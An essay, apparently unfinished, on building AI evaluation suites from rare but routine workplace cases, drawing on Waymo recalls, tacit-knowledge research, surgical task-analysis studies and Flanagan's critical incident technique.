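# Building tests of AI systems from the rare cases that workers handle routinely

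## Cases that are rare in the data but ordinary at work

An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of test cases that people use to judge an AI system, usually before they let it do real work and again whenever they change it. A test case is an input or situation with a stated way of judging the response. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses customer support as an example. A support suite might test refunds, cancellations and escalations. In one test case, a frustrated customer wants a refund, and the agent passes if it verifies the customer's identity, keeps the refund within a set limit, sends a confirmation and stays civil.

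A random sample of past transactions covers common cases well but does poorly on the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the work. Suppose an accounts office sees 400 unusual kinds of invoice, and each kind turns up once in 20,000 invoices. Together they make up 2% of the total, so a clerk who handles 5,000 invoices a year deals with about a hundred of them, or roughly two a week. A test suite of 1,000 randomly chosen invoices would include about twenty from the tail, representing about twenty of the 400 kinds. It would lack the other 380, which the office handles routinely every year.

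The people who deal with these rare cases are practitioners, who do the work for a living, such as bus drivers, ward nurses and invoice clerks. Psychologists have developed ways to interview practitioners about unusual cases, many workplaces collect written reports of them, and developers of automated vehicles keep databases of them. Anyone who builds tests for an AI system can use these methods, reports and databases, but first needs to know which cases are worth the effort.

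### The rare but routine case

A rare but routine case occurs in few transactions or miles, but experienced practitioners know it and have an ordinary way of handling it. A random sample is likely to miss such a case, but practitioners can describe a good response to it, which a tester needs in order to mark the system's answer.

A bus driver comes to a junction where the light is red but a flagger, a road worker who directs traffic by hand, is waving vehicles through. The driver makes sure that the wave is meant for the bus, checks that the cross traffic has stopped, and drives through the red light. On a hospital ward, a nurse notices that two patients have the same surname. The nurse puts a name alert on both charts and, before every dose, checks the first name, date of birth and hospital number against the wristband. An invoice clerk opens a bill made out to a firm that merged into the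 clerk's employer last spring. The clerk finds the old purchase order, confirms that the debt passed to the merged company, and either books the bill there or asks the supplier for a corrected one. None of these workers would think the case worth mentioning, which is one reason such cases are hard to collect.

In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a recall over a problem like the driver's: how its cars respond to people who direct traffic at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to the recall, in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. The recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.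 Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police direct traffic by hand at busy events and during outages, and that seeing them do it is not that uncommon.

An adversarial input is one that somebody builds to make the system fail, for instance by hiding an instruction to an AI agent in the small print of an invoice. The best person to invent one is somebody who knows the system's weaknesses. The merged firm's invoice, by contrast, comes out of the work itself. If a fraudster pretends that a firm has merged and sends new bank details, the clerk's checks are much the same, but the case is adversarial. A left turn across heavy oncoming traffic is hard but common, so any decent random sample contains plenty of them and no one needs to interview a driver to find out that they exist. A catastrophe that nobody has met, such as a ward losing mains power, the backup generator and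 the paper records on the same night, may well belong in a test suite. But nurses have no ordinary way of handling it, so their answers would be guesses.

Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. Hogan asks what happens if the person who waves a car through a red light isn't a police officer. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists failing to follow people authorized to direct traffic as conduct that probably breaks traffic law, and gives police, first responders and crossing guards as examples. A bystander directing traffic at a junction where a power cut has put out the lights is none of these. Experienced city drivers have probably met one, but they probably don't all respond the same way. Some would go when the bystander waves, and others would ignore the waving and treat the junction as an all-way stop. Anthropic's guide recommends test cases on which two domain experts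 would independently reach the same verdict. By that standard, the bystander is rare and familiar but not yet routine, and a tester should find out what drivers agree on before writing the test case.

Whether a case is ordinary also depends on place. On November 6, 2026, highway patrol officers in California held back traffic behind their cars on a freeway while debris was in the road, and a Waymo robotaxi edged toward a gap and tried to get past. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, calls this kind of "traffic break" a routine maneuver. It is routine for Californians, but Hogan had never heard of one before moving there and was confused the first time, though Hogan sensibly slowed down and stayed behind the police. A driver from another state may handle a traffic break well without having a routine for it.

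Flooding is similar. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross. A bus driver in a city with violent summer storms knows which underpass floods first, but a driver in a desert town may never have seen one flood. The case of two patients with the same surname isn't even rare in South Korea, where about one person in five is called Kim. Whether a case is "rare but routine" therefore depends on the job and the place, and a tester who moves a suite to a new city or hospital has to check again which cases qualify.

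A stopped school bus is probably not one of these cases. Such stops are rare per mile driven over a whole year, but anyone who drives through an American suburb at eight on a school morning meets them all the time. A sample from July would miss them, and a better sample would fix that. Common stops can still be hard to handle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars would stop or start to stop for a school bus, then move off before the bus had switched off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations that led NHTSA to open a new inquiry came after Waymo said it had deployed its fix.

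A car might obey an officer who stays in plain view but fail when a truck passes between them. Drivers would probably count these as one kind of case, but a tester has reason to count them as two, since a system can pass the first and fail the second. Every statement about how rare something is depends on a choice like this, because dividing cases more finely makes each kind rarer.

### Two working definitions of "long-tail"

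Two teams building driving datasets settled these questions in very different ways in 2026. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) present KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second driving scenarios recorded in southwestern Germany. Each scenario is a structured description of how a situation unfolds, with video and the path that an expert driver took. The team selected scenarios partly by frequency. They rank the categories in nuScenes, an older and widely used dataset, from most to least frequent, and add up the shares from the top until they reach 80%. They count the remaining categories as long-tail.

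About 88% of nuScenes is daytime driving, which exceeds the 80% cut-off on its own, so night driving counts as long-tail. Straight driving and regular turns make up about 90% of the maneuvers, so all other maneuvers are long-tail too. Overtaking at more than 100 km/h also qualifies, because nothing in nuScenes goes much above 60 km/h. In addition to the scenarios identified by the cut-off, Wagner and colleagues selected construction zones, bad weather, road closures and accidents. They also included ordinary driving at intersections as a declared exception, because an intersection offers more than one workable path and is therefore a better test of whether a model follows instructions.

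*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, from the logs of Motional, a developer of automated vehicles. A clip qualifies only if something unusual causes a clear change in the vehicle's behavior, such as braking, yielding, waiting or changing lanes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored more than 100,000 candidate clips from 1 to 10 using front-camera video. A score of 1 or 2 means normal driving, 3 or 4 means something odd is in view but makes no real difference to the vehicle, 5 or 6 means the vehicle has to adjust, and 7 or above means elevated risk, up to an imminent collision. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed about 82% of them.

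These definitions can disagree about the same clip. Suppose a car drives at a steady speed in its lane along a dry, well-lit, empty road at night. The frequency rule counts this clip as long-tail because it is night. The behavior rule scores it 1 or 2 and discards it, because the car had nothing to react to. The definitions also disagree if a car approaches a green light at noon, an officer in the junction holds up a palm, and the car brakes, waits for the wave and drives straight on. The frequency rule treats this clip as nominal driving because it is daytime and the maneuver is "straight", so it could enter KITScenes only if somebody picked it by hand. Huang and colleagues list a "manual traffic director" among their case types, and a stop like this fits their description of a 5 or 6.

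On these examples, the behavior rule comes closer to what a practitioner would call an unusual case. Night driving makes up about an eighth of nuScenes, but some bus drivers drive only at night. Under the behavior rule, however, Huang and colleagues instruct the model to give a lower score when a critical object is visible and the vehicle does not react to it. Read literally, this lowers the score of a clip in which a car passes a flagger without slowing, which is the clip a tester would most want. The clip might still reach the top of the scale if a crash looked imminent. Otherwise, the human experts would never see it, because they see only clips that score 5 or more.

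Neither rule depends on whether an experienced driver would have an ordinary response, so neither specifically selects cases that are rare but routine. Waymo has also mined a dataset of rare situations, using a different method. These collections can't be used to estimate how often such situations occur in the real world. Huang and colleagues state that their proportions describe a curated benchmark, not the natural frequency of events on the road.

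### The arithmetic of exposure

The case for asking practitioners rests largely on how much work they have seen. Go back to the accounts office and suppose that an invoice to a merged firm occurs once in 20,000 transactions. A random sample of 1,000 contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. A builder who wants a 95% chance of catching one needs a sample of about 60,000. For a random sample of 50, the chance is a quarter of one percent. Anthropic's guide does recommend starting with only 20 to 50 tasks, but it wants them drawn from real failures, and for a system already in use it points to the bug tracker and the support queue. That is sensible advice. It also means that a case of this kind tends to enter the suite after the system has already got it wrong.

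Fifty clerks who each handle 5,000 transactions a year for ten years will see 2.5 million between them, including about 125 merged-firm invoices. If a clerk has a 5% chance of recalling each of these invoices and telling an interviewer about it, the interviews should produce about six reports, and the chance of getting none is about 0.2%. A single clerk would see two or three such invoices in ten years and have only about a 12% chance of reporting one.

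The 5% recall rate is an assumption for the sake of illustration, with no study behind it, and the result depends on it heavily:

| Chance that a clerk recalls and tells a given meeting | Expected reports from 125 meetings | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 6.25 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 1.25 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 0.125 | 12% |

Even at 1%, interviewing the clerks works far better than drawing a random sample of 1,000. At 0.1%, or one story per thousand meetings, most of the advantage is gone, and the interviewer might do as well to spend the time on a bigger sample.

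The calculation also assumes that the cases are spread evenly among the clerks, which is seldom true in real offices. If two clerks look after all the suppliers that still use the old firm's name, they will have had nearly all of the 125 encounters with the case. An interviewer who talks to ten of the fifty clerks, picked at random, then has a 36% chance of reaching at least one of those two, compared with a 71% chance of finding the case if the encounters were evenly spread.

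The estimate of six reports also depends on the assumption that each meeting is a separate event with its own chance of recall. One merger can produce a dozen misaddressed invoices in a month, and a clerk will remember the month rather than the invoices. If the 125 invoices came from ten mergers, and a clerk recalls and reports one merger in twenty, the expected number of reports drops from six to one half. Bunching also hurts the other method if the builder takes a single month's invoices instead of sampling across the ten years.

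The arithmetic depends on all fifty clerks staying for the full ten years, the rate holding steady, and the clerks recognizing the case when they handled it. A clerk who paid the bill without noticing the name would have handled the case but couldn't report it.

Finally, six reports do not show how common the case is. A kind of invoice that occurs once in 2,000 transactions, and that clerks mention only one time in 200, would also produce about six. The interviews can show that a case exists and how people handle it, but its frequency and most estimates of what is still missing have to come from the records.

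## What practitioners know and cannot readily say

The calculation about fifty clerks used an invented figure for how often a clerk recalls a merged-firm invoice and tells an interviewer about it. Even a clerk who remembers the invoice well and is happy to talk may be unable to explain what made the handling good.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but has not put, or cannot readily put, into words. The idea comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who opened *The Tacit Dimension* by remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, is that people can pick a face they know out of a million but usually can't say how they do it. The article objects that "can't" is vague here. It could mean that some parts of the knowledge can never be put into words, or that a person could put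 any one part into words but not all of it at once. An interviewer can help only with the second problem.

### Unsaid, embodied and shared knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because somebody is keeping a secret or doesn't realize what the listener needs to know. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how far the finished product may vary and still be acceptable.

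Collins stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and a bus driver has all of them. The driver knows that the temporary lights by the hospital stick on red after heavy rain, and would say so if asked. The driver also knows by feel how hard to brake on a wet hill without throwing the standing passengers forward. And the driver knows whether to wait for a man running for the bus when it is already four minutes late, which depends on what drivers and passengers in that city think is fair.

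Collins holds that people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but not, as far as anyone can foresee, the collective kind. That possibility is not much help to an interviewer. Polanyi gave a formula for riding a bicycle: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins's comment that no human can ride by the formula but a robot with faster reactions might, which makes this part of cycling "not quite so tacit after all". The article objects that this is a fact about cycling and leaves the cyclist's own knowledge as tacit as before. For interviewing, the objection is surely right, because a robot that rides by the formula would not help a cyclist tell an interviewer how to balance.

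So an interview can reach relational knowledge but only the edges of the other two kinds. A driver can't pass on the feel of the brake but can say when it mattered and whether the passengers stayed on their feet. Drivers also can't state a rule that covers every late runner, but they can judge a particular case. Outsiders may not be able to judge even a particular case well. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) describes a study in which community members and graduate students in social work read Twitter posts for signs of coming violence. The community members spotted details about gangs that the students missed, although the students had formal training and the community members had coached them for the task.

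Even relational knowledge stays hidden if nobody asks the right question. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how physicists in Moscow reported for about twenty years that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly. No Western laboratory could reproduce their best figures until the summer of 1999, when a group in Glasgow succeeded with a Moscow physicist working beside them. By watching the visitor, the group learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread and to spend about half as long pumping out the air before a trial run. They also learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days instead of accepting a repeated reading as the answer, as they once would have.

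None of this is hard to say. A published diagram showed the short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. The Glasgow group didn't know that the thread was worth asking about, which Collins calls "mismatched salience". A software engineer interviewing an invoice clerk is in much the same position, and would benefit from spending a day watching the clerk work first.

### The argument for asking workers

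The case for asking practitioners about rare cases has four premises:

1. They have met the cases.
2. They remember them.
3. They can describe them.
4. Their descriptions hold what a test needs.

The first premise is fairly safe if the builder picks the right people, but a job title doesn't guarantee that someone handles the rare cases often. An open cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through a membrane at the front of the neck and inserts a breathing tube. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) reports that even expert surgeons do not perform it very often.

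Machine-learning researchers have often been careless about whom they count as an expert. Of the 112 papers that Díaz and Smith reviewed, 51 gave no explicit definition of the experts or non-experts involved. The bases they could find for calling someone an expert were profession (31 times), education or certification (30) and work experience (20). They also found that researchers mostly used experts for textbook knowledge. A test builder who recruits by certificate may get people who know the rule about merged suppliers but have never handled an invoice from one. The builder can avoid this by asking candidates what they handled last month and by finding the two clerks who look after the awkward suppliers.

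Interviews that rely on memory can miss rare cases. A ward nurse who is asked whether anything unusual happened this month may well say no. The nurse may have forgotten, may not consider two patients with the same surname unusual, or may have decided not to tell. The interviewer hears the same answer in each case, but each needs a different remedy.

People can forget something within seconds of looking at it. Researchers at the University of Nottingham put drivers in a simulator and had them pull out in front of traffic. On 11 occasions a driver looked directly at an oncoming motorcycle and could not remember it a few seconds later. Anyone who had only questioned these drivers would have concluded that they never saw it. A clerk probably remembers an invoice that took twenty minutes and two phone calls for longer than a driver remembers a glance at a motorcycle, but an interviewer who asks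 about the past ten years is also asking much more of the clerk's memory. Showing the clerk an old invoice from the files and asking what happened helps them remember. The method also doesn't depend on good memories if enough clerks take part.

Practitioners typically don't notice that the rare cases they handle routinely are unusual. The better a nurse is at handling two patients who share a surname, the less it feels like an event. If an interviewer asks for the strangest thing that ever happened on the ward, the nurse will describe something else. It probably works better to ask what a new colleague gets wrong, or what an agency nurse needs to hear before a first night shift. The nurse can answer these questions by remembering what somebody else didn't know, even if the case never seemed remarkable.

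Cues and better questions don't help when a worker chooses not to tell. A driver who followed a flagger's wave through a red light, when company rules say to radio the depot first, has a good reason not to mention it to an interviewer. Pay, anonymity and trust may change the driver's mind. Until they do, the interviewer will hear mostly about cases that people handled according to the rules, and the test suite will overrepresent those cases.

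### What surgeons leave out

The third premise, that practitioners can describe what they know, has been tested directly among surgeons. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), published in *Academic Medicine*, describes how researchers filmed three expert surgeons teaching the cricothyrotomy at the University of Southern California in 2010. The researchers then interviewed those surgeons and three others using cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for drawing out the steps and decisions in skilled work. They drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps and compared it with what the first three surgeons had told their students.

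| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Action | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The surgeons named about half of the actions, but they explained how to do an action only 13% of the time. In the interviews, the researchers first let each surgeon recall the operation freely and then prompted with questions. In free recall, the surgeons described 20 of the 46 steps on average, or 44%. Going by the figures in the table, they had described about 40% while teaching, so free recall yielded hardly more than filming a lesson. Prompting raised the average to 31 steps, or 66%, which still left out a third of the list.

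An earlier study, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008), found much the same. The researchers filmed three surgeons with a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers while they taught a colonoscopy, and told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. The best of them described how to do 50% of the steps and mentioned 43% of the decisions, and the other two did worse on both. One decision on the checklist was how hard the surgeon can push the instrument without causing harm, which seems similar to the driver's foot on the brake. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation, meaning that after years of practice experts perform the steps without conscious attention and lose access to them.

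These studies are very small. In the cricothyrotomy study, three surgeons each had five decision steps to mention, and together they missed about eleven of the fifteen. One more mention would have changed the 73% by almost seven points. The lists of steps are also a problem. They come from interviews with surgeons, so they leave out any step that every surgeon forgot, and the true omission rate could be higher. But a pooled list may also contain steps that some competent surgeons don't use, in which case the researchers would count a difference in technique as an omission. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside standard to compare with and only one analyst.

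Campbell and colleagues turned interviews with six surgeons into a course on cricothyrotomy and randomly assigned 26 students and residents to that course or the usual one. The first group scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical checklist and the second 15.14. This shows that trainees can learn and use the extra material that prompting yields. It is weaker evidence that they became better surgeons, because the checklist came from the same interviews as the course and one of the six surgeons taught the first group.

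A bigger caution for test builders is that both omission studies count steps in one procedure, while a builder wants to collect rare cases. A surgeon who forgets to mention steadying the windpipe may still remember the patient whose neck was so swollen that there was nothing to feel. If experts leave out steps because the steps have become automatic, a case that broke the routine should be easier to recall than the routine itself. A rare case that workers handle routinely falls between the two, because it was a surprise the first time but may have become automatic by the twentieth. The studies give builders a good reason to prompt workers and to expect gaps even after prompting, but the 71% is not an estimate of the share of rare cases that workers would fail to report.

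### The clerk and the missing page

When people do describe their work, they tend to describe the procedure. This is a problem for the fourth premise, which is that the clerk's description will be useful for a test. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, studied an accounting office in a large corporation during the summer of 1979 and recorded the staff's conversations as they worked. The office's procedure for paying a supplier has seven steps. The buying department issues a purchase order and sends copies to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office, which files its copy. The receiving department marks off the goods as they arrive and sends accounting a record. When the supplier's invoice comes, a clerk matches it with the order and the receiving record, and checks prices, quantities and tax. If everything agrees, the office pays, and the clerk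 files the papers behind a copy of the check.

Then a past-due invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had come, but the paid file held invoices for only items 3 and 8. Six items therefore looked unpaid, yet the supplier said that paying for items 6 and 7 would settle the order.

The clerk, whom Suchman calls K, and the supervisor, R, searched the files for another payment. Then K noticed that the invoice for item 8 was marked page two and that page one was missing. The tax on it came to $117, far too much for the three units of item 8 alone. So the missing page must have billed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the office had already paid for them. R told K to call the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for page one.

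No step of the procedure covers any of this. Suchman argues that the procedure describes the intended outcome, and that the clerks have to work out how to reach it in each case. Fikes and Henderson (1980), two of Suchman's colleagues at Xerox, had similarly argued that office work differs in kind from a computer executing a procedure, because workers often have to solve problems to find out what to do next.

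In Suchman's account, the office pays once the history is clear, acting as though the record were complete, and fills in the missing documents afterwards. Suchman insists that this isn't faking. The clerks' job is to produce a record that a stranger can audit, and they do. But the practice makes hard cases difficult to find in the archive. Once the missing first page is in the folder, the case looks like an ordinary two-page invoice. A test case built from that folder would include the page whose absence made the work difficult. A clerk who worries that "we paid first and completed the file later" sounds improper also has a reason not to mention it.

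Suchman was skeptical of interviews for a related reason. People tidy up what they did when they recount it, and Suchman thought only direct observation with a faithful recording captures the actual course of an event. That objection is serious for a study of how clerks work but less so for a tester, because a test case doesn't need the order in which K and R looked through the folders. It does need the documents as they stood when the invoice arrived, and hindsight can distort how a clerk describes them. A clerk who knows the outcome may describe the invoice as "missing page one" from the start, when noticing the gap was most of the work. An interviewer should therefore ask what was on the desk at the beginning and check the answer against dated papers where any survive.

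### Cases without explanations

A test case needs a way to judge the response, but it doesn't have to explain the skill being tested. Polanyi's example of recognizing a face illustrates this. A woman who can't say how she recognizes her aunt can still lay out a hundred photographs, ask a system to find the aunt, and mark its answer without hesitation. Similarly, a bus driver who can't describe the feel of the brake can describe the wet hill, the full bus and the flagger stepping out, and can tell a good stop from a bad one on video.

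Some recent evidence suggests that experts recognize what they know more easily than they state it. *Co-DETECT* (Xiong, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for researchers who sort texts into categories, such as hate speech or not. Experts who do this sorting struggle to write down the rules behind their judgments. The tool uses a language model to apply an expert's draft rules to the texts, pick out those that the rules don't settle, and group them under short descriptions for the expert to accept, edit or reject.

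Of ten users, seven already knew some of the difficult cases in their data, and nine thought the tool might help them find more. Three participants then checked a sample of 41 texts against the descriptions and judged that 33 fitted. An expert often decided in less than five seconds. Five of the ten users co-wrote the paper, so their approval is weak evidence. The speed is more interesting, although deciding whether a text fits a description is easier than deciding whether a nurse acted correctly.

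The most striking figure for the surgeons, that they explained how to do an action only 13% of the time, probably matters least to a tester, who can judge the action's result. The decisions they left out matter more. A decision usually depends on some detail of the situation, such as a swollen neck, and if the worker doesn't mention that detail, the test case will omit it too. The system can't respond to a detail it wasn't given, and when it fails, the tester will blame it for information the interviewer failed to collect.

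Recognition also has to cover more than the final outcome. In Suchman's office, paying the past-due invoice turned out to be correct, so a system that pays every past-due invoice on sight would make the same payment as K and R without checking anything. K could presumably spot the difference at once, because a system that handled the invoice well would find out what happened to the other items before paying, and would ask the supplier for page one.

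## The critical incident technique

The critical incident technique is a way of collecting hundreds of accounts of specific incidents and sorting them into categories. A clerk who is asked how the office pays its bills will probably describe the procedure, but a clerk who is asked about one bill that nearly went wrong has to say what arrived, what somebody did about it and how it turned out.

The American psychologist John Flanagan developed the critical incident technique during the Second World War, in the Aviation Psychology Program of the US Army Air Forces. *John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within and Beyond I-O Psychology* (Cucina and Bowling, 2016) traces it to an attempt to explain why nearly 1,000 trainee pilots had failed training in less than a year. An elimination board heard each trainee's case, and one of Flanagan's staff read the boards' proceedings for specific behavior that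 had led to failure. Flanagan's group then searched reports of bombing runs for reasons the bombing had failed. Both studies used records that the Air Forces already had.

Flanagan also asked pilots to think of a time in combat when they felt disoriented or had strong vertigo, and to describe what they "saw, heard, or felt" that brought it on. According to Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, the resulting lists of what the task demanded were more helpful than the vague descriptions the military had previously used to select and train people. After the war, Flanagan applied the technique widely in industry and published the standard account of it, *The critical incident technique* (1954).

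### What counts as a critical incident

*The Critical Incident Technique in Service Research*, Gremler's review of 141 studies, repeats a definition of an incident as an observable human activity complete enough to support conclusions about the person who acted. "On the last day of March I paid the roofer twice" describes an incident, but "Month-end is always chaos here" does not, because it mentions no specific action. The event must have actually happened, and the person who reports it must have done it or seen it first-hand.

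An incident is critical if someone's action clearly helped or harmed the aim of the work. It doesn't have to be an emergency. For example, a nurse who reads a wristband, sees the wrong first name and takes the tablets to the next bed has a critical incident to report, even if neither patient finds out.

Definitions differ on how much the action must have mattered. Woolsey asks for a "significant" contribution. Petiot, Kermarrec and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Critical Incident Technique to explore situational emotional labor*, quote a stricter definition from Flanagan, which requires the behavior to be "outstandingly effective or ineffective" in the observer's opinion. They study how sports coaches and physical education teachers manage their feelings at work, so they look for emotionally significant events. That criterion would work badly for finding rare but routine cases, since a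 clerk is unlikely to feel strongly about an invoice they know how to handle.

### The five steps

Flanagan's method has five steps: state the aim of the work, set the specifications, collect the incidents, analyze them, and report the results. A tester could apply these steps to an accounts office, for example.

The aim has to be clear enough for a clerk to tell which events count. From "Pay each genuine bill once, in full and on time", a clerk can tell that a double payment is worth mentioning, even if somebody caught it, whereas "Handle invoices well" is too vague. Woolsey found this one of the harder steps. For a study of close friendships, experts suggested "social support" as the aim, which was also too vague, and Woolsey eventually asked for events that had strengthened or deepened the bond. People who know the work may also disagree about its aim. A finance director may want to pay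 as late as the contract allows, while the clerks want suppliers to stop phoning.

The specifications define who may report, about which activity, over what period, and how an interviewer decides whether an event was important enough to include. Because the purpose is to cover the whole activity, Woolsey considers including some people of every relevant kind more important than having a representative sample. In the accounts office, the tester should therefore interview the two clerks who look after the awkward suppliers, and whoever covers for them in August.

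Most studies collect incidents by interview. Cucina and Bowling quote Flanagan's sample questions, which begin with "What were the general circumstances leading up to the incident". The interviewer then asks what the person did that was so helpful, and "Why was this so helpful in getting your group's job done?" The answers supply the situation, the action and the reason for thinking the action good, all of which a tester needs.

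It helps to try out the wording of the questions first. Questions about "your best friend" irritated some men in Woolsey's study because they didn't have one best friend, and "close friend" worked better. Asking clerks about "exceptions" could cause similar trouble in an office where the word means a particular screen in the accounting software. In another study, Woolsey and a colleague sent people the aim and the questions several days ahead so that they had time to think.

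To analyze the incidents, researchers write each one on a card, sort the cards into piles, name the piles, and start again if the piles aren't useful. Woolsey calls this the most difficult and frustrating part. How to sort depends on what the results are for. A trainer might group incidents by the skill the clerk needed, but a tester should group them by what made the case different from a normal one, because the test has to reproduce that difference.

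Someone else then sorts the same incidents into the finished categories. Andersson and Nilsson (1964), in *Studies in the reliability and validity of the critical incident technique*, suggested that the result is acceptable if independent sorters place 75% to 85% of incidents in the right category and 60% to 70% in the right subcategory. Subcategories matter most to a tester because rare kinds of case will mostly be found there, and at that level sorters disagree about roughly a third of the incidents even when the result is acceptable.

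Woolsey advises researchers to describe each category in their report through a typical incident, because unusual incidents at its edge illustrate it less well. This suits readers of a psychology journal, but a tester should keep the unusual incidents too, since they may be the cases that a random sample would miss.

### When to stop collecting

The sample size is the number of incidents, not people. According to Woolsey, Flanagan thought a simple activity might need only 100 incidents and a complex one 2,000 to 4,000. The researcher keeps a running count of new critical behaviors and can stop when 100 more incidents add only two or three. Woolsey had planned to interview 80 people about their friendships and stopped at 70.

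Researchers can divide one event into many incidents. *Ambulance professionals' adaptations in prehospital services* (Erga, Sollid and Aase, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Norwegian ambulance workers, who each described one successful mission in detail. The analysis extracted 450 critical incidents from these accounts, such as preparing everything possible while waiting for a second ambulance. That is well above Flanagan's lower limit, but a tester who wants different situations would find only 20 in the study.

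Andersson and Nilsson tested the technique on about 1,800 incidents from the work of Swedish grocery store managers. By the time they had classified two-thirds of the incidents, 95% of the subcategories had appeared. Woolsey adds that the interviewer and collection method only slightly affected the number and structure of the incidents, and that other ways of studying the job yielded no new information.

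This is good evidence that the technique can map the main parts of a job without endless interviews. But the 95% is a share of only the subcategories that appeared in the 1,800 incidents, so it leaves out any kind of event that no one reported. The last 600 or so incidents also still added a few new subcategories.

Researchers call the point at which further incidents add almost no new categories saturation. How soon it comes depends on how broad the categories are. Take the accounts office with 400 unusual kinds of invoice, and suppose that each report from a clerk is equally likely to concern any of them. An analyst sorts the reports into 20 broad categories, such as "supplier's name does not match", with 20 kinds in each. On average, the reports would cover the following:

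| Incidents collected | Categories found, out of 20 | Kinds of invoice found, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.9 | 89 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 158 |
| 500 | 20.0 | 286 |
| 1,500 | 20.0 | 391 |

The second hundred incidents would add almost no categories, so the analyst could stop at 200. At that point the office would have about 242 kinds of unusual invoice that no one had mentioned. An invoice to a merged firm and an invoice with the firm's name misspelled would fall in the same category, and the analyst might have heard of only one of them. If the analyst counted new kinds of invoice instead of new categories, the same rule would extend the interviews to about 1,500 incidents, and only about nine kinds would be missing.

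So a tester should apply Flanagan's rule to the kinds of case that need separate tests. Even then, the rule will overstate how complete the collection is in a real office, because clerks are far more likely to report some kinds than others. Statistical estimates of how many kinds remain unseen can help, but they also rely on what people reported.

The findings also depend on who reports the incidents. Gremler describes a 1990 study by Bitner, Booms and Tetreault, who analyzed 700 incidents from customers in three service industries and found three types of employee behavior that made customers satisfied or dissatisfied. When Bitner and colleagues later asked employees, they found a fourth type, how staff cope with problem customers. Another 700 incidents from customers might well not have revealed it, since few customers would describe themselves as a problem.

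### Incidents from office work

In *The Critical-Incident Technique In Job Behavior Research*, Stitt-Gohdes, Lambrecht and Redmann describe using the technique in a study of American office workers, which they reported in 1998. Volunteers across the country interviewed 65 people who spent more than half their working time at a desktop computer. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked each person for an important experience that showed what they did well and one that showed a problem they "could not solve quickly". They also asked how people had learned their skills, where they turned for help and when they had felt incompetent.

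The lead researcher read 11 of the transcripts and drew up 67 codes, or labels for themes. After the other two researchers had read the same 11, the team added six more codes. At least two of the three read each remaining transcript, and they went through every page together until they agreed on the coding. They counted a theme only once per interview, so that one person who talked a lot about printers couldn't raise that theme's ranking.

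Technical problems came up in 36 of the 65 interviews (55%), reliance on other people for information or work in 20 (31%), new software in 18 (28%) and difficulty getting accurate information in 11 (17%). One person reported no problems.

This is about the right level of detail for planning a course in office skills, as the researchers intended, but it is too coarse for building tests. "Getting accurate information" could cover the missing invoice page in Suchman's accounting office, a wrong tax code or a customer with two addresses. A tester would have to go back to the 11 interviews and read the stories. The team also settled its codes after reading only 11 transcripts. The coding sheet had room for more, but the total was still 73 at the end. Perhaps the later interviews contained no new themes, or perhaps the coders found it easier to fit an odd story under an existing code than to create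 another one.

### A clerk's incident, from question to category

Suppose a tester asks an invoice clerk about the last invoice that didn't fit the normal procedure. The clerk remembers one from Tuesday. The firm that services the office's elevators sent invoice number 0047, and the accounting software rejected it as a duplicate.

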